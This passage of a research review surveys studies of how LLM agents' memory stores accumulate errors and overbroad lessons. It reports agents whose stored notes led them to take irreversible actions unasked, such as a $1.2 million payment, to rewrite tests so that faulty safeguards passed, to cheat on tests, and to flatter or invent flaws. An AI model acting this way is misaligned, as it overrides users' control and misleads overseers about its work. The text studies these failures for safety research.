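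They measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. These figures can't be used to rank the models because the method of checking answers differed between them. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results show that l was far from zero even for a model that was then near the frontier.

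For the full loop, the researchers used BIRD, a benchmark on which an agent turns questions into database queries. The agent worked through 1,534 questions, retrieving the four most similar past attempts each time and seeing whether it had graded them as correct. Because the search ranked records by similarity alone, an undeserved pass did not make a wrong record more likely to appear. It could only make the agent trust the record more. (In a store that ranks records by grade, the agent would also retrieve it more often.)

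The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the records it retrieved was both wrong and trusted, and 61% when all of them were. The coupling, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to all the data, is 0.38. The grader passed 76% of wrong attempts and 90% of right ones. With these values, the equation predicts that 45% of trusted records will be wrong, and Asadolahi and colleagues observed 42%. If the equation leaves out the effect of stored errors on later answers, it predicts 28%.

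This agreement is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than it looks. The calculation without feedback uses an error rate of 32%, but the same agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the grader passed that agent's attempts at the same rates, 43% of the trusted attempts would be wrong without feedback. That is slightly closer to the observed figure than the model's prediction is.

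Questions with clean retrieved records may have been easier for this agent, for instance because they concerned a database it handled well. The coupling was between 0.32 and 0.40 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which is evidence against this, but the levels are broad. When the researchers withdrew trust from records that failed certain automatic checks, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, which is better evidence that trusted errors do harm. Even without that correction, when 42% of the store's trusted records were wrong, the agent did slightly better than the one with no memory, which scored 52.4%.

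### An append-only store that the agent fills itself

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a simpler loop with no grading. The store begins with ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. False records give the value with one digit changed. At each step, the agent retrieves eight records at random, answers a plain question about the fact, and stores its answer as a new record. It repeats this 150 times without removing any records. The main experiments used five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and started with nine false records out of ten.

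An invented fact leaves the model nothing to rely on except the store. Its contribution can therefore be described by the copy function c(j), the chance that it gives a false answer when j of the eight retrieved records are false. The researchers measured this function by counting answers. If f is the false share of the store, the chance that the next record is false is

g(f) = sum over j of c(j) × P(j of the 8 retrieved records are false),

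and a store of n records changes on average by

(g(f) − f) / (n + 1)

with each write. The false share tends to rise when the model gives false answers more often than the store contains false records, and to fall when it gives them less often.

The share of false records in the store also has a limit below 100%, because the store starts with one true record that no later write can remove. After 150 writes it holds 160 records, of which at most 159 (99.4%) can be false.

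In the first 15 runs, eight stores ended with 7% to 31% of their records false, and seven with 51% to 99%. Four of those seven finished within two records of the ceiling. Chen, Chen and colleagues then ran the experiment on 44 new topics with all five models. Of these 220 runs, 39 ended at or below 31% false, 173 at or above 51%, and only eight in between. The nearly even split in the first 15 runs was due to the choice of topics, but the results still fell mostly into a low group and a high group.

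At the end of the 220 runs, most stores were almost entirely false, while a minority had lost most of their errors. The stores were 79% false on average, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of that figure, so a designer could not infer the typical outcome from the average alone.

Chance in the first few steps seems to decide much of the outcome. In two runs with the same model, the agent's first search returned seven false records and one true one. The agent answered correctly in one run, and the store finished 7% false. In the other it gave the false value, and the store finished at the ceiling. The two runs concerned different invented facts, so chance may not fully explain the difference. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction a store had moved after two steps matched its final outcome. The researchers don't know why the outcome is settled so early. Average drift doesn't explain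 it, because drift was downwards at the start for four of the five models, and most of their runs in the larger experiment still ended mostly false.

The copy function predicts how often each model's stores end up mostly false. The researchers replaced each model with a program that gave false answers at the measured rates, and its results were within nine percentage points of the model's for all five models. A copy function measured on only three topics was much less accurate, predicting that 9% of one model's stores would end up mostly false when 68% did. A model's tendency to copy evidently varies with the topic, so a designer would have to measure it on many topics.

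Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested stores that began less than 90% false, using one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. Half of the stores that began 10% false ended mostly false, as did 75% of those that began evenly split. With ten records in the store and eight retrieved at a time, even a single false record appears in most early searches.

Larger models were also affected. Memory stores that began 90% false were still mostly false at the end of all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. The researchers had predicted this in fewer than half of the runs. Both models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

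The models copied false records less often when the records concerned real facts than when they concerned invented ones. The researchers took 36 capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and planted the name of another real capital as the false answer. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied them 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best, compared with 100% for invented facts in the same experiment. A model may still repeat a false record about something it would have got right with no memory.

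The direction of drift was also predictable for real facts. When a small fraction f of the stored records is false, a search that returns eight records has a probability of about 8f of including a false one. If the model copies a lone false record with probability c, the next record is false with probability of about 8fc. This is greater than f when c is above 1/8, so the false fraction then tends to grow. Comparing the measured c with 1/8 predicted the direction correctly in 353 of 360 runs, and only 1.4% of the stores ended in the middle range.

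An append-only store never deletes anything, so a majority of false records makes the correct ones harder to find but doesn't remove them. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 12% to 23% of the time with a single search. With eight separate searches, they answered correctly at least once for 62% to 75% of the questions. An agent's wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the correct record is missing.

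All the results so far assume that the agent retrieves records at random, which few real agents do. Chen, Chen and colleagues also used two models and ten topics to test a search that ranks records by similarity to the question. The table shows the share of stores in which most records were false at the end.

| Search | Store begins 10% false | Store begins 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 93% |
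| Ranked by similarity | 3% | 100% |

Random search keeps changing the evidence the agent sees. In a preliminary check, a ranked search for the same question instead returned the same eight records at every step, so the agent kept giving much the same answer. The store then moved further towards whichever side it had started on. As with Alice's graduation date, the search could not rank true records above false ones. With ranked search, the first few records about a subject could therefore matter far more than later ones.

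### Why one loop settles and the other splits

The difference is more likely to come from how much each agent depends on its memory for the answer than from append-only storage, which both agents used. The database agent receives a new question each time and can work out a query from the database itself. Even when all four retrieved records were wrong but trusted, it got 39% of questions right. The agent in the second loop answers the same question 150 times and can learn an invented fact only from its store.

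The equation for the self-grading agent supports this explanation. It has one settling point when coupling is weak, but in the illustrative example, a coupling of 0.75 gave two, and the store's starting point determined which one it reached. The second loop resembles this two-outcome case, but random retrieval adds enough chance that stores with the same starting mix can end at opposite extremes.

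| | Self-grading agent | Self-filling store |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Attempts a new task each time | Answers one question repeatedly |
| Source of new errors | The agent's own mistakes, at a base rate e0 | Almost entirely copies of false records |
| Check on what it trusts | Its own grade | None |
| Search | By similarity in the experiment | At random in the main experiments |
| Predicted outcome | A stable share of wrong records, unless coupling is strong | Mostly true or mostly false |

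The self-grading model fits agents that save their attempts at coding, database or similar tasks and judge those attempts themselves. Examples include Memento, the design that Asadolahi and colleagues rebuilt for their experiment, and ReasoningBank, which draws strategies from attempts the agent has judged. However, the model describes averages, so an agent with a low overall error rate could still fail repeatedly at one kind of task if its store holds mostly bad examples of that task.

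The second model fits an agent that saves its own conclusions about a subject and consults them when the subject comes up again. A research agent that keeps notes on a company might work this way, as might the recruiter's agent if it stored its answer each time someone asked about Alice's experience. Such systems usually use similarity search, so the ranked results are probably the better guide, and a store that starts mostly right or mostly wrong should tend to stay that way. Questions that vary in wording would retrieve more varied records, which might restore some of the randomness.

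Neither model includes a user who corrects a mistake or an agent that rereads the original document. Either would add true records from outside the loop. Many deployed memory systems also replace or delete records. In those systems, the last true record about a subject can disappear, and the ceiling of 159 in 160 no longer applies.

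## Lessons and preferences stored too broadly

An agent can make bad decisions even when every record in its memory is true. Suppose the recruiter asks the agent to delete some old drafts and, when the agent asks for confirmation, replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent records that the recruiter said not to ask for confirmation, which is true, but omits that the recruiter was talking only about the drafts. A month later, it sends forty rejection emails without asking, including one to a candidate the recruiter wanted to interview.

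### The scope of a record

A record's scope is the set of situations where it properly applies. A record may apply only to one task, one occasion, a certain level of risk or a particular person. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), for instance, includes cases in which a user likes to decide quickly and the agent wrongly applies that preference to a decision shared with other people.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe two ways in which an agent can go beyond the proper scope. They write H for the interactions from which the agent forms a memory and m for the memory itself, and define three sets:

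- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from H is warranted.
- sc(m) is the set of situations that the wording of the memory covers.
- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent π acts on the memory.

If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent has written the note too broadly (write-time overgeneralisation). If the agent acts on the note in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m), it has applied a sound note too broadly (read-time overgeneralisation). The recruiter's agent made the first mistake. It would have made the second if its note had mentioned only the drafts and it had still sent the emails unasked.

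Liang and colleagues give a minimal example. Acting at once is right in one context, c0, and harmful in all others, where checking first is safe. The agent can keep the context in its note or drop it:

m_full = (act, c0)
m_gist = (act, ·)

An agent that follows a note's exact wording does no harm with m_full. With m_gist, it acts immediately in every context, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c0), the probability that a task falls outside the original context. If one in ten later tasks falls outside that context, the rate is 10%. m_gist still gives the right action in c0, so testing it on the task that produced it would not reveal the problem.

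### From small chores to large payments

Liang and colleagues call this failure the memory trap. To measure it, they had agents form memories in harmless scripted sessions and then gave them new tasks in fresh sessions. They chose each new task to fall outside sc(H). The agent had either no memory, a raw transcript of the earlier session, or a note that the same model had written during that session. The software loaded the memory automatically, so the results did not depend on retrieval.

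In the first experiment, agents formed memories during 20 small coding tasks, such as deleting a to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, the user objected with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the task and wrote its memory note.

The new tasks were 300 simulated cases with much higher stakes, which a model rated at a median of 9 out of ten, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 cases, the agent could find a reason to consult the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. An action counted as unsafe if it was irreversible and the agent took it without asking or checking.

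In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied the configuration without checking in all ten runs with the note, and in none of the ten runs without memory.

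The table shows the share of unsafe actions on the 200 tasks where the agent could ask the user.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Notes raised the unsafe share for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from below 1% to between 35% and 81% when the results are split by type of task and include the optional-check cases. The notes came only from coding chores, yet they did about as much harm in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding tasks. They also led agents to skip checks that would not have interrupted anyone, although the user had objected only to being asked.

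A request for speed had a similar effect. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here" at the start of a chore, only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that chore. The notes raised the unsafe share to between 51% and 72% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 13% and 28% for Opus 4.7.

### Feedback and failing tests

In the second experiment, on feedback, some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, while others complained that lenient feedback had let their errors through. Agents with notes from the second group then criticised good work. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of 40 sound arguments without memory and in 60% with these notes. Fable 5, which the permission notes had hardly affected, went from at most 4% without memory to 54%.

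Notes about kindness had the opposite effect. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. In one example, Opus 4.7 had comforted a user who had failed an exam. With nine of its ten notes, it then approved a solution containing the false step 66/1326 = 12/221. Without memory, it missed the error in two of ten runs.

How widely the preference should apply is less clear here than in the payment case. Someone who has complained about lenient feedback probably wants stricter comments on their next argument too. But they have not asked the agent to invent flaws, so the finding holds even if the preference should apply fairly widely.

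In the third experiment, agents repaired out-of-date software tests. The code was correct and the agents could not edit it, so the right repair was to change the test. After ten such sessions, the agents were given 50 new cases in which the test was right and the locked code had a fault in a safeguard. They should have left the test failing and reported the fault. When Sonnet 5 had its notes, it hid the fault in 82% of runs, compared with 3% without memory. In one case, Opus 4.7 noticed that the code gave unknown users permission to delete, but still rewrote the test to expect this.

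Each model had only six sets of notes in this experiment, so individual notes may have had a large effect on the results. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the faults after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, which is hard to explain by the amount of experience alone.

Liang and colleagues also used these notes on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbid changing the tests. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. The rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues conclude that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models are more susceptible, the reverse of the pattern for unsafe actions.

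It would be a mistake to treat Fable 5 as immune, because its result partly reflects the scoring, which counts any run that reaches 300 messages as honest. Among runs that finished, its cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 60% to 95%. This comparison is imperfect because memory also changes which runs finish.

### Why accurate transcripts also did harm

A raw transcript contains the original request in its context, so sc(m) equals sc(H). Any unwarranted action it causes must therefore come from how the agent applies it. Transcripts raised the share of unsafe actions to 10–60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so these models evidently inferred a general permission from a record of a specific one.

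The effect was largest in 47 tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these runs, whether it was given a transcript or a note. On the other 153 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. Liang and colleagues could not explain the difference, which could come from the model's reasoning, the structure of batch tasks or the length of the transcript. Transcripts of test repairs were mostly harmless, and only Sonnet 4.6 hid more faults after reading them.

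The same problem limits what an auditor can learn from the text of a note. The researchers had a model rate the breadth of 599 permission notes on a scale from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect others). It rated 93% of the notes broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average. But notes at level 2 or below still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for notes at level 4, so an auditor who approved only the narrower notes would have prevented little harm.

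Wording may still matter for some models. When the memory file already held a long, unrelated profile of the user, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer notes as standing rules, and its average unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%. The standing rules it did write were about as harmful as before, so the improvement probably came from the other notes. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent reduction.

That test of profiles is the closest the study comes to testing a mitigation. Liang and colleagues propose three mitigations but did not test them. Developers could train models to record who gave a permission, for which task and on what occasion, and to treat preferences as evidence when the stakes are high. Agents could also ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to do something irreversible.

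The study shows that the trap exists, but not how often it occurs in practice. The sessions were scripted, the later tasks were designed to expose the fault, and five of the six models were from the Claude family. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes, but it hid 96% of the faulty safeguards when it had those notes, compared with 36% without memory. A deployed agent would also have many other records, and its search might not return the harmful one.

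Other work confirms that agents lose the limits attached to information when they store it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memory of two agent frameworks after conversations in which someone had made a proposal. One of them, OpenJarvis, kept the scope restrictions on only 4% to 11% of the restricted proposals it stored. When the frameworks stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the underlying model.

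Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran 24-turn routine conversations on OpenClaw, a personal agent, with four models from outside the Claude family. They scored changes to the agent's long-term files for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and unchecked autonomy. Average scores were 3.9 to 6.7, close to those from conversations in which an attacker had planted an instruction. But they scored the stored text, and Liang and colleagues' results cast doubt on how well such ratings predict behaviour.

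### False explanations of failure

An agent can also store a lesson from its own experience that is too broad or wrong. In Reflexion, an early design for learning from failure, the agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (*Honest Lying*, 2026) studied old logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They call it "memory confabulation" when an agent stores a false diagnosis and keeps acting on it, even though it sees the correct task again at the start of every attempt.

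They measure the problem by the reflection repetition rate, the share of reflections after the first that are at least 85% similar to an earlier one. The rate was at least one half in 16 of the 50 task environments that needed any reflection. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 environments named the object that the task was about. In one, the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

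To see whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so most of these tasks may have been too hard for the model anyway. The comparison with the original runs is also doubtful, because they report an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these environments with memory but elsewhere count none as solved within ten.

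They then had a program extract the evidence of failure, such as actions to which the simulator had replied "Nothing happens", and gave it to the agent to explain. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory at all. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in every reflection without this help but solved only two environments, so naming the object is evidently much easier than finding out what went wrong.

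More recent models still make such mistakes, though generally fewer. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a manual inspection of lessons written by Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6. In some lessons, the agents had turned unsupported explanations of a failure into rules for later action.

### Errors that an agent endorses

In the self-grading loop described earlier, an agent trusts wrong work because it has graded the work as correct. An agent can also recognise that an attempt failed and still store the mistake as advice, which *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the self-confirmation trap. In the paper's example, an airline doesn't let customers pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so, the payment fails, and the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order. It then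 stores advice to reorder the steps and try again, with the forbidden payment still included.

Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work between several models:

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts with the task rules and the feedback from tools, and proposes one to three lessons with conditions for their use.
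3. The two models that made the attempts separately review each lesson. The system stores it only if both approve.

Human annotators examined stored lessons from a set of retail customer-service tasks. They judged 22% of the lessons to be self-confirmation traps when one agent reflected on its own single attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank, 11% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by the same model, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators examined, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

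The review was also tested on one fixed pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct. Out of every 100 lessons, the two reviewers together would keep about 66 of the 80 correct ones and two or three of the 20 wrong ones. The stored lessons would then be 96.5% correct, but almost a fifth of the correct lessons would be lost.

Zhu and colleagues warn that different models may share the same errors, but this test shows little sign of that. One reviewer passed 40% of the wrong lessons and the other passed 32%. If they erred independently, both would pass about 13%, and in fact both passed 12%. The reviewers might make the same errors more often when the mistakes in the lessons are subtler, especially as each reviews lessons drawn partly from its own attempts.

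The researchers also tested whether trapped lessons affect behaviour. They took retail tasks for which the search had returned a confirmed trap and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with a corrected lesson. The lesson made the error more common in these selected cases, but the agent often made it without the lesson too.

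On new tasks in three customer-service domains, an agent succeeded in 85.1% of cases with memory from Execute-Distill-Verify, 81.1% with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 76.4% with no memory. The final review seems to contribute only a small part of the benefit. On repeated retail tasks, the success rate was 88.6% with the review, 87.1% without it and 82.9% with reflection on a single attempt. The reviewers judge lessons on existing evidence without trying them on new tasks, so they could approve advice that is correct for the four attempts but wrong elsewhere.

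### Lessons drawn from luck

A sound decision can fail by chance, and an agent that looks for a lesson in the failure may learn to avoid the better option. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured this with 11 models, fixing the design and analysis before the main experiment.

Each of 256 invented scenarios had a recurring job and two tools for it. In a log of past runs, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%, at the same cost. A scripted agent had just used one of the tools, and the researcher had assigned the result. A model then wrote a lesson about that run, using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. In a fresh session, the same model saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

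After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given a lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% when they were given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written as if the same run had succeeded. The models could see the log and the failure in every condition, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools.

Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the scenarios, the log did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have pointed to a continuing fault. The lesson's effect in those scenarios was about 18 percentage points. Where the log stated that each failure was a one-off event, the effect was about 4 points, and the choices behind it were plain errors.

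Lucky successes did almost no damage. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses a separate instruction after a failure, under which the model must explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, and this presupposes a mistake. Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions. The first was to have the writer judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The second was to use a single instruction for successes and failures and allow the writer to recommend no change.

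The table gives the share of worse choices after a chance failure for the six models with the clearest effect.

| Model | Usual instruction | Judge the decision | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
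| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, the first change lowered the rate to 7.5% and the second to 3.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, even with the usual instruction. In one scenario, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance". Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the better models write better lessons or read them more carefully.

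Some of the harmful lessons were reasonable in their proper scope. One lesson from Qwen 3.8 Max was to switch to the other backup tool if the first failed and the current run allowed another action. The model then applied this lesson to its first choice in a new run, where nothing had failed. Liang and colleagues found the same read-time mistake with transcripts, though Nakayashiki did not measure how often it occurred.

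Nakayashiki tested one lesson at a time in artificial scenarios, and the models named a tool without running it. None of the failures meant that a tool had become less reliable, so the revised instructions might also stop an agent from learning that a tool is broken.

### What a check for support lets through

A check for factual support, such as the one Zhang and Li propose, compares a record with its source. The note "The recruiter said not to ask for confirmation" would pass, because the recruiter did say that. A stricter check could reject the note for not mentioning the drafts, but only if the designer included scope in the test. Even then, the agent might apply the corrected note too broadly.

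Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test the effect of a lesson on behaviour instead. Their system attaches a precondition to each proposed lesson, adds the lesson temporarily, and compares the agent's performance with and without it on three sets of tasks. One set contains tasks where the lesson should help, another contains similar-looking tasks where it might mislead, and the third contains tasks that the agent already solves. The system stores the lesson if

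average gain ≥ η, share of misleading cases ≤ δ, and average loss on solved tasks ≤ β,

where η, δ and β are limits that the designer sets. If a lesson helps but fails in a group of cases that a narrower precondition could exclude, the system narrows it once and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson. With this method, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful.

Such a test could catch a note that is worded narrowly but leads the agent to act too broadly, if the test tasks include situations where the agent would do so. The test also needs a reliable way to score each task. A benchmark provides one, but an agent that has just learned a user's preference about confirmation usually has no set of high-stakes tasks for testing that preference safely.

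Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, needs no test tasks. A separate model reviews the changes to long-term memory after each conversation and reverses those it considers dangerous. This brought their harm score close to zero, but the score again measures only the text, and the model also reversed many harmless changes. Neither method would reliably stop an agent from misapplying an accurate transcript. Preventing this seems to require a safeguard when the agent acts, such as the confirmation before irreversible actions that Liang and colleagues propose.

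## Write isolation: keeping new material apart until it is consolidated

An agent that stores material as it arrives can save a slip of the tongue before the speaker corrects it. Write isolation holds the material in a buffer first. Wu and colleagues built GAM around this idea. GAM answers questions about long conversations better than several earlier systems, but the experiments don't show whether less contamination is the reason.

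### What write isolation means

A memory has write isolation if new material cannot change its lasting level until a defined condition holds. Let L_t be the lasting level after step t, B_t the buffer, x_t the new material, and r_t the release condition, which equals 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. Then

- if r_t = 0, L_t = L_{t−1} and B_t = B_{t−1} + x_t;
- if r_t = 1, L_t = merge(L_{t−1}, B_{t−1} + x_t) and B_t is empty.

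The designer chooses the release condition and how to merge the new material. Mem0 considers changes to long-term memory after every pair of messages, so its condition is in effect always met and it has no write isolation. Wu and colleagues say that MemoryOS has none either, which seems too strong. MemoryOS extracts lasting facts from a topic only when the topic's "heat" passes a threshold. This is a release condition, although it doesn't depend on whether the topic is finished.

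Write isolation keeps new material out of long-term memory until it is consolidated, but it doesn't limit who may read a store. A company could bar its recruiting agent from the payroll records and still let it write every guess about a candidate straight into long-term memory. Under write isolation, the agent can still use buffered material in the current conversation. If the recruiter gives a wrong date, the next reply may repeat it even though long-term memory hasn't changed.

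A buffer delays the storage of new memories but doesn't necessarily check whether they are true. If it releases them when the session ends, for example, false statements can enter long-term storage. An admission gate can check facts, but it may store them immediately. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* proposes combining the gate's checks with the buffer's delay. New memories would spend a probation period in a "hot" buffer and move to long-term storage only after the agent had verified them again, removed duplicates and scored their importance. The proposal doesn't specify how long probation should last or what the agent should do if the buffer overflows before it ends.

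The design in *MRMS* (2026) has two stages because a write records only that something occurred. Consolidation may later turn that record into a durable fact.

### How GAM moves a conversation into long-term memory

GAM stores memory as graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links. An event graph holds the current conversation, and a topic network forms the lasting level. Material passes from one to the other as follows:

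1. GAM adds each utterance to the event graph and links it to the one before.
2. At the end of a session, at a natural pause, or when the buffer exceeds 2,048 tokens, a language model reads the buffered conversation and lists the points where the subject changes completely.
3. If the subject has changed, a model writes keywords and a summary of one or two sentences. GAM creates a topic node that holds both the summary and the full raw text.
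4. GAM finds the five existing topics whose embeddings are closest to that of the new summary. A model labels the relation between the new topic and each of the five, for example as support, contradiction or cause, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, GAM links the two topics.
5. GAM archives the event graph, links it to the new topic node and empties the buffer.

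Formally, the release condition is

b_t = 1 if Δ(event graph, topic network) > ε, and 0 otherwise,

where Δ is the difference in meaning between the buffered conversation and long-term memory. GAM never calculates Δ, and ε has no numerical value. The model's judgement in step 2 replaces both. But the model sees only the buffered conversation, so it detects a change of subject within that conversation, not a departure from what is already in long-term memory. A long discussion can also fill the buffer before its subject changes. GAM may then split it into two topics and rely on the links between them to bring the parts back together.

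Suppose the recruiter says that Alice graduated in 2015, then checks the application and corrects this to 2012. They discuss her experience, and then the recruiter asks about booking a meeting room. A system that writes after every exchange might already have stored 2015, but GAM has only added the utterances to the event graph. When the session ends, one model call detects the change of subject, and another summarises the discussion of Alice from text that includes both the mistake and the correction. GAM might link this new topic to an earlier discussion of the vacancy. It then archives the utterances and clears the buffer.

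The summary may still wrongly give 2015. To answer a later question, GAM first finds relevant topics and their neighbours in the network, then ranks the individual utterances archived under them. The recruiter's correction is among those utterances, so the agent can answer correctly if the search ranks it highly enough.

If the recruiter gives 2015 in a separate conversation a month later, GAM adds a second topic and leaves the first intact. A model may label the two topics contradictory, which would help the search return both dates, but GAM has no step for deciding between them.

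### What the experiments measured

Wu and colleagues tested GAM on LoCoMo and on LongDialQA, a set of questions about the scripts of *The Big Bang Theory*, *Friends* and *The Office*. The table gives average F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the six other systems, Mem0 had the highest average with every model.

| Model | LoCoMo, GAM | LoCoMo, Mem0 | LongDialQA, GAM | LongDialQA, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
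| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.27 | 30.11 | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.00 | 35.38 | 12.55 | 10.27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.38 | 37.29 | 11.86 | 11.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.14 | 40.37 | 11.18 | 10.90 |

GAM's lead on LoCoMo shrinks from 6.2 points with the weakest model to 2.8 with the strongest. All four models are small and old, so little can be inferred about GAM's lead with a current model. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored higher than GAM on questions about time, 56.42 to 51.96. Wu and colleagues suggest that consolidation may lose some exact chronology.

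The study scored answers but did not measure a contamination rate, so it doesn't show whether GAM stores fewer false records than Mem0. It also left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. Ha and colleagues traced nearly all errors on questions of this kind to the step that writes to memory.

Further tests on LoCoMo with Qwen2.5 7B removed parts of GAM or changed how it divides conversations.

| Version of GAM | F1 |
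|---|---|
| Full system | 40.00 |
| Without the extra ranking signals | 35.94 |
| Without the topic network | 35.07 |
| Without state switching | 32.58 |
| Without the event graph | 25.06 |
| Full system, with 40% noise in the topic boundaries | 38.60 |
| Divided by whole session | 36.59 |
| Divided into windows of 256 tokens | 34.23 |

GAM's state switching alternates between buffering and consolidating, so removing it comes closest to testing write isolation. Without it, the score fell by 7.4 points, but the paper doesn't specify what the system did instead. It may have written every utterance to the topic network or consolidated at other times.

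Removing the event graph lowered performance the most, and the largest drop was on questions that need a single fact, where F1 fell from 54.58 to 26.68. Loss of detail would explain this at least as well as contamination, because GAM draws its answers from the archived utterances.

The versions that divide a conversation by session or by window also hold material back until a unit is complete, so they test the timing of release rather than isolation itself. In the noise test, the researchers deleted or shifted boundaries with a probability of 40% and inserted false ones in proportion. This lowered performance by only 1.4 points, so GAM's advantage seems to depend little on finding the exact end of a topic.

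GAM's scores also fell as its memory grew. Average F1 was 0.65 after three sessions, 0.57 after 15 and 0.48 after 27. Interference between memories could cause such a decline, but so could the difficulty of searching through more records.

### The argument for write isolation

Wu and colleagues don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. Errors enter memory mainly when the agent writes.
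2. Direct updates expose settled records to passing noise.
3. The agent can tell noise from substance once a topic is complete.
4. Consolidation adds no errors of its own.

The first has partial support from the experiments described earlier, in which writing and updating caused at most about a third of the wrong answers to answerable questions, but most of the invented answers to unanswerable ones. Isolation also still requires one write, because the buffer must eventually update long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, lists consolidation at the end of a session among the channels through which material enters long-term memory. Waiting gives errors fewer chances to enter, but a coherent falsehood can still enter during consolidation.

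### Do direct updates damage settled records?

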